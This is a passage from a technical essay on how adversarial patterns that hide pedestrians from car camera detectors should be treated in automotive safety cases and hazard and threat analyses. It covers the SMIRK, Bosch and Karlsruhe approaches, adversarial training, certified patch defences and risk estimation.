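They then checked a network they had trained on JAAD, a public collection of videos from cars. Because they had written the requirements down first, they could identify the gaps in the data in detail. The videos contained no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The network's average miss rate, calculated over a range of false-alarm levels, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that a public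 collection like JAAD could not support the safety case.

Gauerhof and colleagues' assessment mentions adversarial attacks under a data requirement that calls for images reflecting the effects of identified system failures, such as lens damage. They judged the requirement unmet partly because the videos contained no such images and partly because nobody had tested the network with adversarial attacks. This is an odd place for an attack test, since an attack such as a patterned jacket involves no component failure, but it suggests that they considered the test part of the safety evidence.

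SMIRK's developers adopted that data requirement almost word for word but left out the remark about attacks. Gauerhof and colleagues had counted the missing attack test as a shortfall, whereas Borg and colleagues called their safety case complete without one. The two teams could disagree because the requirement does not specify whether it covers attacks.

### Who discharges the assumption of no attackers

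All safety cases rest on assumptions, and Paterson and colleagues point out that a case's argument holds only when its assumptions and stated context hold. Leaving something out is therefore normal, provided that someone else supplies the evidence for it, which engineers call discharging an assumption. For example, SMIRK's argument assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and cites the hazard analysis as support.

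Defenders of SMIRK's approach can argue that "no attackers" is an assumption of the same kind. In their view, a security team assesses the threat and orders the tests, and the safety case needs only one line referring to the security file.

Borg and colleagues state that they exclude adversarial attacks in their paper's background section and in a list of priorities, but they do not include the exclusion as an assumption in SMIRK's safety argument. There, they claim that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements throughout the operating conditions, with no exception for clothing designed to fool the detector.

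The security work might not cover the jacket either. The 2021 assessment lists data poisoning (corrupting the images from which a neural network learns) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the finished neural network) as subjects for outside audits by machine-learning experts. A pattern in the street involves neither. The carmaker would lead the security effort, but the supplier holds the detector and its training data. If the carmaker concentrates on the in-vehicle network and the supplier relies on the carmaker, neither will test the detector against the jacket.

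The assumption is also too narrow, because "no attackers" excludes a person who wants to cause a crash but not a protester in an anti-surveillance shirt. A more useful assumption would be that no known pattern hides its wearer from this detector for so long that the car can't stop in time. Engineers can test that without guessing at anyone's motives. The safety case would cite the results file and give the date after which engineers must repeat the tests.

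Leaving attacks out of SMIRK's safety case endangers nobody, because SMIRK detects only simulated pedestrians. But Borg and colleagues offer the safety case as a starting point for other projects, and a supplier who adapts it for a real car would inherit the unstated assumption that nobody will attack the system.

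## The Bosch scheme: an attack as a triggering condition

Engineers at Bosch started from the weaknesses of neural networks and included attacks among the things that expose them, whereas SMIRK's developers started from the system's safety requirements and left attackers out. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) listed nine "safety concerns" about networks that perceive a car's surroundings. Abrecht and colleagues revised the list in 2024 after discussions with other safety experts, and it now has fourteen concerns. It identifies the problems that a safety case has to address.

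### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in the network, so it comes one step before the SOTIF chain begins. In one of their examples, the concern is that the training data contains no images of signs like a new stop sign. The first such sign on the road is the triggering condition, the network fails to recognise it, and the car may not stop. If the network misclassifies the new sign as another one that also requires stopping, the error causes no harm.

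| Group | Safety concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Nobody can specify the operating conditions in full; the data cover them incompletely; the world changes over time | Fashions change after training |
| Data and data sets | Test images too similar to training images; poor labels; biased data; data from other sensors or places | The images show few wheelchair users |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of training choices; unreliable confidence scores; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A pattern on a jacket lowers the detector's score |
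| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intended, specified and actual behaviour; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases | A miss at 500 metres counts as much as one right in front of the car |

The data and network concerns are specific to deep learning, while the open-world and evaluation concerns would apply to any perception component. Abrecht and colleagues grouped them this way so that each team in a company can find the concerns it is responsible for.

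The Bosch scheme lists concerns instead of errors because the same error can have different causes that need different remedies. A detector may miss one pedestrian who is carrying an umbrella because no training image showed one, and miss another because of an adversarial pattern. Adding images of umbrellas to the training data would address only the first error.

A German research project on safe AI for automated driving used the original list to structure its safety argument. Abrecht and colleagues say the idea also influenced ISO/PAS 8800.

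### Brittleness and the things that expose it

Brittleness was on the original list, where Willers and colleagues used it to cover noise, bad weather, shifted or rotated objects and adversarial examples. Abrecht and colleagues kept it unchanged, and their 2024 paper adds an example that involves no optimisation, in which a guitar pasted over a picture of a monkey makes the network detect a person. Brittleness can also appear between video frames, when a detector finds an object only sporadically although the scene has barely changed.

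In Abrecht and colleagues' stop-sign example, an adversarial patch exposes the sign detector's brittleness, and the car may not stop. At the zebra crossing, the pattern on the woman's jacket or a low sun could expose the pedestrian detector's brittleness in the same way. An engineer can therefore list the jacket and the sun under one concern and check which remedies would help with both. Abrecht and colleagues name adversarial training and sensor fusion as remedies for adversarial examples, and note that fusion also helps when predictions flicker over time.

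In the same year as the first Bosch list, engineers at Valeo and Volkswagen classified attacks differently. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, sort network weaknesses into five kinds. "Lack of robustness" covers dirt, raindrops and insects on the lens as well as adversarial stickers. Changes in weather, lighting and pedestrians' clothing come under "lack of generalization", the inability to cope with scenes unlike the training data. The low sun and the adversarial jacket therefore expose different weaknesses in this scheme. Both teams treat attacks as part of the safety argument and disagree only about whether to group them with weather conditions.

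### The argument for including attacks

The argument for including attacks is that the weakness is in the network, whoever or whatever triggers it. Willers and colleagues consider it a prerequisite of SOTIF that engineers understand a system's limitations and the conditions that can reveal them. An engineer who knows that a printed pattern hides people from the detector, but omits it because only a malicious person would use it, leaves a known limitation out of the analysis. The detector would also miss someone who wore the pattern innocently.

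Willers and colleagues include only some attacks. Changing pixel values inside the car requires access to its image memory, which is hard to repeat on many cars, so they regard this threat as probably negligible. They take patches more seriously because the attacker only has to change the surroundings, which affects every car that passes. They also count stickers on the camera lens as a physical attack. No standard prescribes which attacks to consider, so each project has to choose and justify a threat model (a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do).

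Under the Bosch scheme, safety engineers treat an attack as a triggering condition, but they still need someone who can assess attackers, because a threat model is a security engineering tool.

Yan and Yin also argue for bringing adversarial examples into SOTIF work, while acknowledging that researchers usually classify them under cybersecurity. They connect them with three difficulties of SOTIF: the huge number of rare scenarios, the complexity of automated driving, and the uncertainty of AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Hostile objects and altered signs are part of a car's operating environment. Yan and Yin also suggest that engineers use universal adversarial examples, which work on many images, to simulate bad weather and sensor failures in tests.

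The evidence for that suggestion is weaker than it looks, because one of the two works that Yan and Yin cite for it is ImageNet-C, a collection of images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur. Their survey lists ImageNet-C among the black-box attacks. If fog counts as an attack, then attacks can stand in for weather, but this doesn't show that a computed pattern can.

The scope of the standard is a bigger obstacle. Willers and colleagues worked with the 2019 version, which did not yet exclude cybersecurity threats. Abrecht and colleagues cite the 2022 edition and still use an adversarial patch to illustrate the standard's causal model, which is consistent with the standard only if the exclusion is read narrowly. The network's weakness is a good reason for safety engineers to know about the pattern, but it does not mean that ISO 21448 requires them to.

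Listing the jacket as a triggering condition also doesn't help engineers estimate how many people will wear one.

### Do natural and adversarial errors share a cause?

If the same weakness made detectors vulnerable to both bad conditions and attacks, reducing one vulnerability should also reduce the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found such a close connection in image classifiers, which give each picture a single label.

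Their argument is geometric. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value makes a classifier err in a share μ of noisy copies of an image. If the classifier is linear, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. For the small images Ford and colleagues used, with 3,072 values, that is 5.54.

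Noise of size 5.54 causes an error only once in a hundred tries, while a change 24 times smaller, of size 0.23, always causes one if it is in the right direction. This ratio grows with the size of the image, and would be about 1,000 for the street images of Feifel and colleagues, which have 6.3 million values. On this account, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because any roughly linear classifier that occasionally errs under strong noise must also have errors very close to the clean image, which an attacker can search for.

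Real networks are not linear, but those Ford and colleagues tested on photographs had errors at about the predicted distances. Adversarial training also made the networks better at handling noise, and training on noise made them moderately more robust to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise gave little protection, but they used handwritten digits. Digits were also an exception in the tests by Ford and colleagues, where adversarial training made a network more resistant to small deliberate changes but no better at handling noise.

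The connection does not extend to all natural conditions. With the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network also did much worse in fog. Training on noise had similar side effects in a network that classifies larger photographs, as the next table shows.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
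|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Even the improvement under noise was fragile. At the strongest noise level, the network trained on noise was 57% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues tested it on JPEG versions of the noisy images. The compression was not an attack, and people can hardly see the difference it makes. A car's camera also compresses and processes images, so a detector's robustness in the laboratory may not carry over to the car.

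This theory applies less directly to a printed jacket because the jacket's pattern is a large change to a small area, whereas Ford and colleagues analysed small changes spread over the whole image. The patterned posters that Wu and colleagues tested lost most of their effect when turned upside down, and ordinary camouflage hardly affected the detectors in *AdvTiles*. Both results suggest that a computed pattern affects detectors in a way that unusual clothing does not.

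Recent results on detectors don't settle the matter. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that three recent YOLO models and RT-DETR, a transformer detector, all lost accuracy steadily as artificial corruption of the images became more severe. Newer designs are therefore still brittle when images degrade without an attack.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested many detectors under corruptions and attacks. Most detectors that were more accurate on ordinary images were also more accurate under the fast gradient sign attack, while the number of parameters made no difference. This pattern could reflect higher starting scores rather than a common cause. If an attack halves every detector's score, one that scored 50 drops to 25 and one that scored 40 drops to 20, so the better detector stays ahead without being more robust.

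Brittleness is therefore better understood as a name for several related weaknesses than as a single cause. The name is useful because it reminds engineers to check each weakness. A detector that does well in fog still needs to be tested with a patterned jacket, and one that resists the jacket may be worse in fog. The argument for including attacks as triggering conditions still holds, because it requires only that the weakness be in the network, even if different triggers expose different weaknesses.

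### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy that Willers and colleagues discuss. Instead of minimising a network's error on ordinary images, developers minimise its error on the most damaging version of each image that they can find. In symbols, they look for the network parameters w that minimise

average over images x of [ max over allowed changes δ of J(w, x + δ) ],

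where J is the error measure. For each batch of images, an attack algorithm first searches for damaging changes, and the developers' software then adjusts the network to cope with them. The usual algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and returns to the permitted range whenever it has gone too far.

Willers and colleagues point out that developers can replace the small pixel changes with rotations or stickers. For a pedestrian detector, developers could paste a freshly optimised pattern onto the people in each training image. The optimisation may not find the most damaging pattern, so the network may still be vulnerable to a more damaging one.

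The method also takes much more computing. A ten-step search means running the network forwards and backwards about eleven times per image instead of once. Yan and Yin describe several ways to shorten this, including one that trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, in two days on four graphics processors. They still consider the amount of computing an open problem.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is more serious for safety. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training may worsen performance on normal images and robustness to some corruptions. They give this as their first example of the side effects of training choices, a concern they added in 2024. Yan and Yin write that the gap between accuracy with and without attacks is still huge on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, and that robust object detection for automated driving is still a long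 way off.

A manufacturer that uses adversarial training therefore has to show what the training made worse as well as what it improved. The safety case could compare how often the detector misses nearby pedestrians before and after the training, separately for fog, dusk, rain and various kinds of clothing. It should also include patterns that the developers did not use in training, because the clothes tested by Zhang and colleagues succeeded more than 64% of the time against each of nine defended detectors.

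Many defences have failed soon after publication. Willers and colleagues list three examples: distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs; compressing the image before detection; and hiding the gradients that attackers use. Ford and colleagues offer an easy check for such failures. They tested several defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy under random noise. If a supplier claims that its classifier resists small deliberate changes, but the classifier handles random noise no better than it did before the defence was added, the supplier may have tested it with too weak an attack.

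### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Such a proof would be valuable in a safety case because it does not rely on how hard the testers searched for attacks, but its usefulness depends on the limits.

One widely used method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the formula for the total change that the answer is certain to withstand:

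R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the share of copies with the most common answer and p₂ the share with the next most common. For example, if σ is 0.25 and the shares are 99% and 1%, R is 0.58.

The certified limit is far too small to cover a pattern on a jacket. At 22 metres, an A4 pattern fills about 23 by 32 pixels, or 2,208 colour values at three per pixel. If the pattern changes each value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change is 0.5 × √2,208, or 23.5, which is 40 times the certified limit.

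Other researchers have built defences specifically against patches that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) provided the first useful guarantees against such patches, though according to the paper they covered a limited share of objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) increased that share considerably. The method draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and then the other, running an ordinary detector on the uncovered part each time. If at least one of the resulting images contains none of the patch but enough of the object, the detector can still find the object there. A final step merges duplicate boxes in a way the attacker cannot use to delete the correct one.

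Xiang and colleagues certify an object in a test image only if the method finds at least part of it, with the right class, for every position where the attacker could place the patch. The table gives their results for a square patch covering 1% of the image, on two collections of everyday photographs.

| Detector and photographs | Average precision without defence | Average precision with defence | Certified, patch far from object | Certified, patch close to object | Certified, patch on object |
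|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The defence reduced average precision by only about one point, much less than the accuracy losses that make adversarial training difficult to justify. But a patterned jacket is a patch on the object, and for such patches Xiang and colleagues could certify between 12 and 23% of objects. The share that survives an attack may be higher, because an attacker may be unable to hide some of the objects that lack a certificate.

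The figures do not transfer directly to a car's camera. In the street images of Feifel and colleagues, a patch covering 1% of the image would be 145 pixels square and would cover most of a woman at 22 metres, who is only 190 pixels tall. An A4 sheet at that distance covers 0.035% of the image, so a manufacturer would have to calculate new certificates for patches of realistic size.

If the pedestrian wears the pattern on an A4 sheet on her chest, a horizontal line at her waist would remove it and leave her legs, from which the detector might still recognise a person. If the pattern covers her whole outfit, removing it also removes nearly all of her, wherever the lines are placed. The defence therefore does not protect against the clothing that has worked best in physical tests.

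Processing time is another problem. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to process 120 partial images for every camera frame, each half the size of the original on average. SMIRK took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process a full image. At that rate, processing the partial images one after another would take about 3 seconds, longer than the car needs to cover the last 22 metres at 30 km/h. Parallel hardware would shorten this, but cars have limited computing power.

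*DetectorGuard* instead raises an alert when it detects a possible attack. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, it raised false alerts on 1.4 to 5.2% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, even the lower rate would mean about 17 false alerts a minute.

### Attacks as a search for failures

An attack algorithm is also useful for testing because it searches for the conditions in which a detector fails. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Engineers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. When a search finds a new failure, it turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, which they can then address.

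Random testing is slow at finding rare failures. If the detector fails in one of every 10,000 combinations of clothing, light, posture and distance, 1,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of including a failure. A search can instead use the detector's confidence score as a guide. It might start with a pedestrian who scores 0.9, try darkening the coat or lowering the sun, keep whichever change reduces the score most, and repeat until the score falls below the detection threshold.

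Willers and colleagues recommend such search-based testing to find out how sensitive a network is to particular operating conditions. The search can be limited to coats that shops sell and light that occurs in nature. Such a search involves no attacker, so a team that excludes attacks, as SMIRK's developers did, could still use it. Engineers can also estimate how often the resulting combination occurs, for instance how many people wear dark grey coats at dusk. They cannot make such an estimate for a pattern that someone might compute.

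A safety case should report the miss rate from a representative sample separately from the worst cases found by a search. Willers and colleagues warn that artificially adding rare critical scenarios to a test set can distort the estimate of average performance. If a search finds 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, that does not imply a 5% failure rate on the road, because the search was designed to find failures.

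A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than a certificate, because a better algorithm might find one. Searches also usually rely on simulated images, and Willers and colleagues warn that images that look realistic to people may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. So engineers would have to reproduce the most important failures with real clothes and the production camera.

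### Hardening against rare inputs

Including attacks in the safety analysis could make cars less safe if it led manufacturers to protect against rare patterns at the expense of ordinary pedestrians. Let m₀ and m₁ be the shares of ordinary approaches in which the detector misses a pedestrian for too long, before and after hardening. Let a₀ and a₁ be the same shares for pedestrians wearing a hostile pattern. If such pedestrians make up a small share f of the total, hardening reduces the number of dangerous misses only if

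f · (a₀ − a₁) > m₁ − m₀.

Suppose that hardening cuts the rate of dangerous misses from 60% to 20% for pedestrians wearing a computed pattern, but raises it from 10 to 12 per 100,000 approaches for everyone else. Hardening then reduces dangerous misses overall only if more than one pedestrian in 20,000 wears such a pattern. No one is known to have used one against a car in traffic, so the hardened detector would almost certainly endanger more people than it protected.

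This is a good argument against some kinds of hardening, but not against testing, because a manufacturer needs a₀ for the calculation and can learn it only by attacking its own detector. It may then decide to leave the network unchanged and let another sensor trigger emergency braking. This does not reduce the camera's accuracy in fog, but it may cause more needless braking.

The balance can also change quickly. If a pattern that works on a popular car spreads online, f may rise within days, but training and validating a new network take much longer. A manufacturer could so prepare a hardened version in advance and install it only when people start to wear the pattern. Willers and colleagues already recommend monitoring and updating networks throughout a car's life, partly to deal with brittleness.

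They leave open how much mitigation is enough, because for many of these methods nobody can derive a threshold that separates a safe network from an unsafe one. The manufacturer has to set the threshold and defend it in the safety case. For the jacket, that means stating how common the pattern would have to become before the company changed the detector, and how the company would know that the pattern had become that common.

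## The Karlsruhe proposal: one assessment for hazards and threats

Deciding how common a hostile pattern must become before a manufacturer changes its detector requires a judgement about attackers, which safety engineers are rarely trained to make. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose analysing the same network for safety and security in one workflow. They work in Karlsruhe, at the FZI Research Center for Information Technology and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

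The proposed workflow runs a HARA and a TARA side by side. Both begin with the same description of the system, a neural network that takes camera images and passes a list of detected objects to the planning software of a car at Level 3 or above. The HARA then identifies hazards and produces safety goals, while the TARA identifies threats and produces decisions about how to treat each risk.

Pavlitska and colleagues apply this to the five network weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues had described in 2020.

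| The network lacks | Hazard in the HARA | Example of a threat in the TARA | Risk level of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake or steer in time | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot find failure modes before they matter | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
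| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Someone inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | Someone places a crafted object in the scene | High |

The two analyses can rank the same weakness differently. Pavlitska and colleagues consider a lack of plausibility relatively harmless for safety but more serious for security, because an attacker can deliberately show the network things that make no physical sense. A team that ran only the HARA would give this weakness a lower priority.

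### From a malfunction to an ASIL

A HARA starts with a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for an obstacle. Engineers combine the malfunction with driving situations, and each dangerous combination is a hazardous event. They rate every event for severity (up to S3), exposure (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives a shortcut for the standard's table, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. An event with a lower sum, or with a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL. For an event that could kill someone (S3), the results are as follows.

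| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (most drivers can prevent the harm) | No ASIL | A | B | C |
| C3 (hardly anyone can) | A | B | C | D |

According to the same 2018 paper, controllability will generally rise to C3 once a car drives itself, because the person inside may be unable to take over.

Engineers then write a safety goal for the event, for instance that the car shall brake for any pedestrian in its path. The goal and the components that have to achieve it inherit the event's ASIL. For ASIL D, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation, but it sets no such target for ASIL A.

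### From an asset to a risk level

A TARA starts with something worth protecting. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the steps that ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes. This is how they apply to a pedestrian detector.

1. The analysts list the assets. Pavlitska and colleagues find six and examine the three that network weaknesses affect directly: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and its outputs.
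2. They describe how an attacker could compromise an asset and what damage would follow, for example that a printed pattern removes a pedestrian from the output and the car hits her.
3. They rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They do this separately for safety, money, operation and privacy.
4. They work out the attack paths that would bring the threat about.
5. They rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one usually counts.
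6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

For severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a value of 2 if feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. The two procedures share part of their rating scale. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) takes its safety impact criteria directly from ISO 26262, so a pedestrian's death gets the top rating in both.

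In a HARA, analysts assume that the failure happens and estimate how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous. In a TARA, they estimate how difficult it would be to cause the failure. Neither procedure includes an estimate of how many people will try to cause it.

### The ratings for lack of robustness

In the HARA, the hazard is that crafted inputs cause a misclassification and the car crashes or misses an object. Pavlitska and colleagues rate its controllability C3, since a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Their safety goal is to make perception models robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. Because it includes the environment, this goal covers the printed jacket, which SMIRK's developers had excluded from their safety requirements.

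The TARA contains three threats that exploit the same weakness.

| Threat | Attack feasibility | Risk level | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone places a crafted object in the scene | Medium, because it requires physical access | High | Robust training and detection of attacks |
| Someone uploads manipulated images to the training data | High, because this is easy to do | High | Monitoring the integrity of the data set |
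| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium, because the attacker has to get close | High | Physical robustness and adversarial training |

The Karlsruhe proposal rates the impact of the sticker as high because it could cause a crash. Its scales have three levels (low, medium and high), while the standard's have four. All three treatments reduce the risk. The only risk it treats as acceptable, with monitoring, is a delay in the network's output.

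Pavlitska and colleagues assigned these ratings using their own judgement, without incident data or input from a wider group of experts. They call this reliance on judgement the main limitation of their analysis.

Other analysts might well choose different ratings. A carmaker that records its own training images would probably dispute that manipulated ones are easy to insert, or at least that this is easier than putting up a poster. The paper rates the feasibility of confronting the car with an unfamiliar object as medium because such inputs are rare, but rarity describes how often the object turns up by chance, and an attacker can produce one at will. The controllability ratings also seem to be based on two different cars. For crafted inputs there is no driver, whereas implausible outputs are rated C2 because the driver may regain control.

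The safety goal also contains no number, so a test team could not tell whether a detector meets it. A usable version would specify how long the detector may miss a pedestrian in the car's path, at what distance and with which patterns. Hazard analyses already have a place for the time limit, called the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault may last before it can lead to a hazardous event.

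### ASIL D or ASIL A

A driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in town is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Describing the situation in too much detail would lower this to ASIL A. An analyst who takes exposure to mean the chance of meeting an attacker, and therefore rates it E1, also gets ASIL A. If the car has a driver and controllability is C2, an E1 rating lowers the result from ASIL C to no ASIL.

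Some descriptions of the method encourage this reading. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) explains exposure as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard during operation. If the hazard is "an attacker fools the network", it is certainly infrequent.

ISO 26262 defines exposure more narrowly, as how often the vehicle is in a situation that would be dangerous if the failure happened at that moment. The failure itself is not part of the rating. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial hazard analyses, follows this structure by keeping the malfunction fixed in every entry and varying the manoeuvre, road layout, speeds and other people on the road.

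Brakes show why the standard separates exposure from failure rate. They hardly ever fail, but analysts rate exposure by how often a driver needs them, which is on every trip. If analysts used the failure rate instead, brakes would get a low ASIL and the manufacturer could develop them with less care, even though they are reliable partly because the standard's requirements are strict.

The jacket belongs with the causes of the failure, along with low sun and reflective strips, even though it is out in the street like the weather, which ISO 26262 counts as part of the situation. Ice on the road makes a failure to brake more dangerous because the car needs more distance to stop, whereas the jacket causes the failure. If the detector missed the woman for some other reason, she would be in just as much danger without the jacket. Without a person on the crossing there would be no danger, so the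 pedestrian belongs in the exposure rating.

Treating causes as situations would also let a manufacturer split one hazard into many rare situations and give each a low rating. Low sun at a certain angle, large umbrellas, reflective strips on black clothes and computed patterns are all rare, so each could get E1 and ASIL A. But they all lead to a car not braking for a pedestrian, which is ASIL D.

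So E4 is the defensible rating, and the warning in ISO 26262 against overly detailed situations supports it. But the missed pedestrian was already ASIL D before attackers were considered, so adding the jacket to the possible causes leaves the level unchanged. This also casts doubt on the Karlsruhe workflow's practice of giving each of the five weaknesses its own ASIL. A HARA rates the hazardous event rather than its causes, and a lack of generalisation and a lack of robustness can both make the car hit the same person in the same street.

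ASIL D also does not make a detector robust. The measures it requires mostly prevent design errors and hardware faults, and a network can miss the jacket without either. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the hazard that needed a SOTIF assessment had no ASIL. Pavlitska and colleagues chose the HARA and the TARA because the main automotive standards prescribe them and define their steps. Under ISO 21448, the dispute about exposure would arise only when the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

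### Can an attack have a frequency?

The remaining risk from any cause is roughly

R = λ · h,

where λ is how often the cause occurs, for example per million crossings, and h is the share of those occasions that end in a collision. For low sun, engineers can estimate both. For a computed pattern they can measure h on a test track, but there are several reasons to distrust any value of λ.

One is that attackers choose the place and time. Suppose each traffic situation s makes up a share w(s) of all crossings, and the detector fails in a share q(s) of those crossings. For ordinary pedestrians, the failure rate is the average, the sum of w(s)·q(s) over all situations. An attacker who knows the car can pick the situation with the largest q(s). If there are 1,000 equally common situations and the detector always fails in one and never in the others, the average is 0.1%, but the attacker succeeds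 every time. Improving the detector in ordinary traffic may leave the attacker's success rate unchanged.

Attackers also adapt to defences, unlike hazards such as glare. When engineers make a detector resist a popular pattern, someone can compute another. A fall in recorded attacks after an update might mean that the defence works or that attackers have switched to a pattern nobody has noticed yet, so the old count is a poor guide to the next year's attacks.

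The third difficulty is that all cars with the same network share its weaknesses. Under ISO 26262, analysts ignore the number of vehicles fitted with a system when they rate exposure. That makes sense for faults that occur independently in each car, such as a broken camera. Suppose a million cars each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing to detect a pedestrian and killing them. On average there is one death a year, and the chance of more than ten in the same year is about one in 100 million. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance each year that somebody posts a pattern that makes this network miss pedestrians, and that 100 deaths follow. The average number of deaths and the risk per car are unchanged, but the company and the authorities face a very different problem because the deaths would come together.

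Natural weaknesses are also shared, and any Honda CR-V of the same version probably had the same trouble with reflective strips. But people wearing reflective strips do not coordinate, so their accidents are spread over years and places. An attacker can exploit the shared weakness on many cars in one evening. Breier and Hou observe, for hardware attacks, that when all units of a type contain the same secret, an attacker can use any of them. Similarly, an attacker needs access to only one car to prepare an attack on a detector, and can buy that car and test patterns on it in a garage for as long as they like.

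Some crimes do have a measurable rate. Insurers can price burglary, even though burglars choose their houses and adapt to new locks, because they have records of many burglaries. No one has a record of computed patterns used against cars in traffic. If Waymo's 270 million driverless miles contained no such attack, the usual statistical rule would put the rate below one per 90 million miles at the 95% confidence level. That bound holds only if somebody would have recognised an attack and if attacks occur at a steady rate, which they would no longer do once a pattern file worked on a popular car.

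A manufacturer can still record what its experts believe about λ. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* does this in its train example, where it calls the likelihood of adversarial examples negligible. Such a belief is reasonable for setting priorities if it is dated and someone reviews it, but it is too weak to be the only reason a safety case contains no test.

### Feasibility in place of frequency

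The obvious reply is that λ is unnecessary. In a TARA, analysts rate how difficult an attack is, which they can do before anyone has tried it. The safety case can limit h for a stated scenario, for instance by requiring the car to stop in at least 99% of approaches at 30 km/h when a pedestrian wears any pattern from an agreed set.

A limit on h also lets the manufacturer calculate how common attacks can become before the risk is unacceptable. If society would tolerate one such collision in 100 million crossings, and patterns defeat the car in 1% of approaches, the manufacturer could accept one attack in every million crossings. It then has to watch for signs that attacks are becoming that common, which is easier than predicting their number. The limit covers only the patterns in the set, and somebody has to keep adding new ones.

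Feasibility ratings also have weaknesses. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a rating method, but an annex gives three examples. The simplest is based only on how remote the attacker can be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access. An adversarial jacket is hard to classify because it needs no network and never touches the car. An analyst who classed it as physical access would rate its feasibility very low, which with severe impact gives a risk value of 2 out of 5. Pavlitska and colleagues also cite physical access as the reason for their rating, but they rate feasibility as medium and risk as high.

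The second method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software weaknesses. Breier and Hou calculate that it has the same bias. A path that needs physical access can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

The third method adds up points for the effort an attack takes, so more points mean lower feasibility. It covers every kind of attack, but Breier and Hou found that its results depend heavily on whether somebody has already published the attack method. One of their four hardware attacks, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip, could receive any of the four ratings depending on the attacker and on what was already known. The next table applies the same points to the jacket. The levels chosen in each row are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

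| Factor | First person to compute a pattern for this car | Someone who downloads the finished file |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months (17) | Up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge of the system | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
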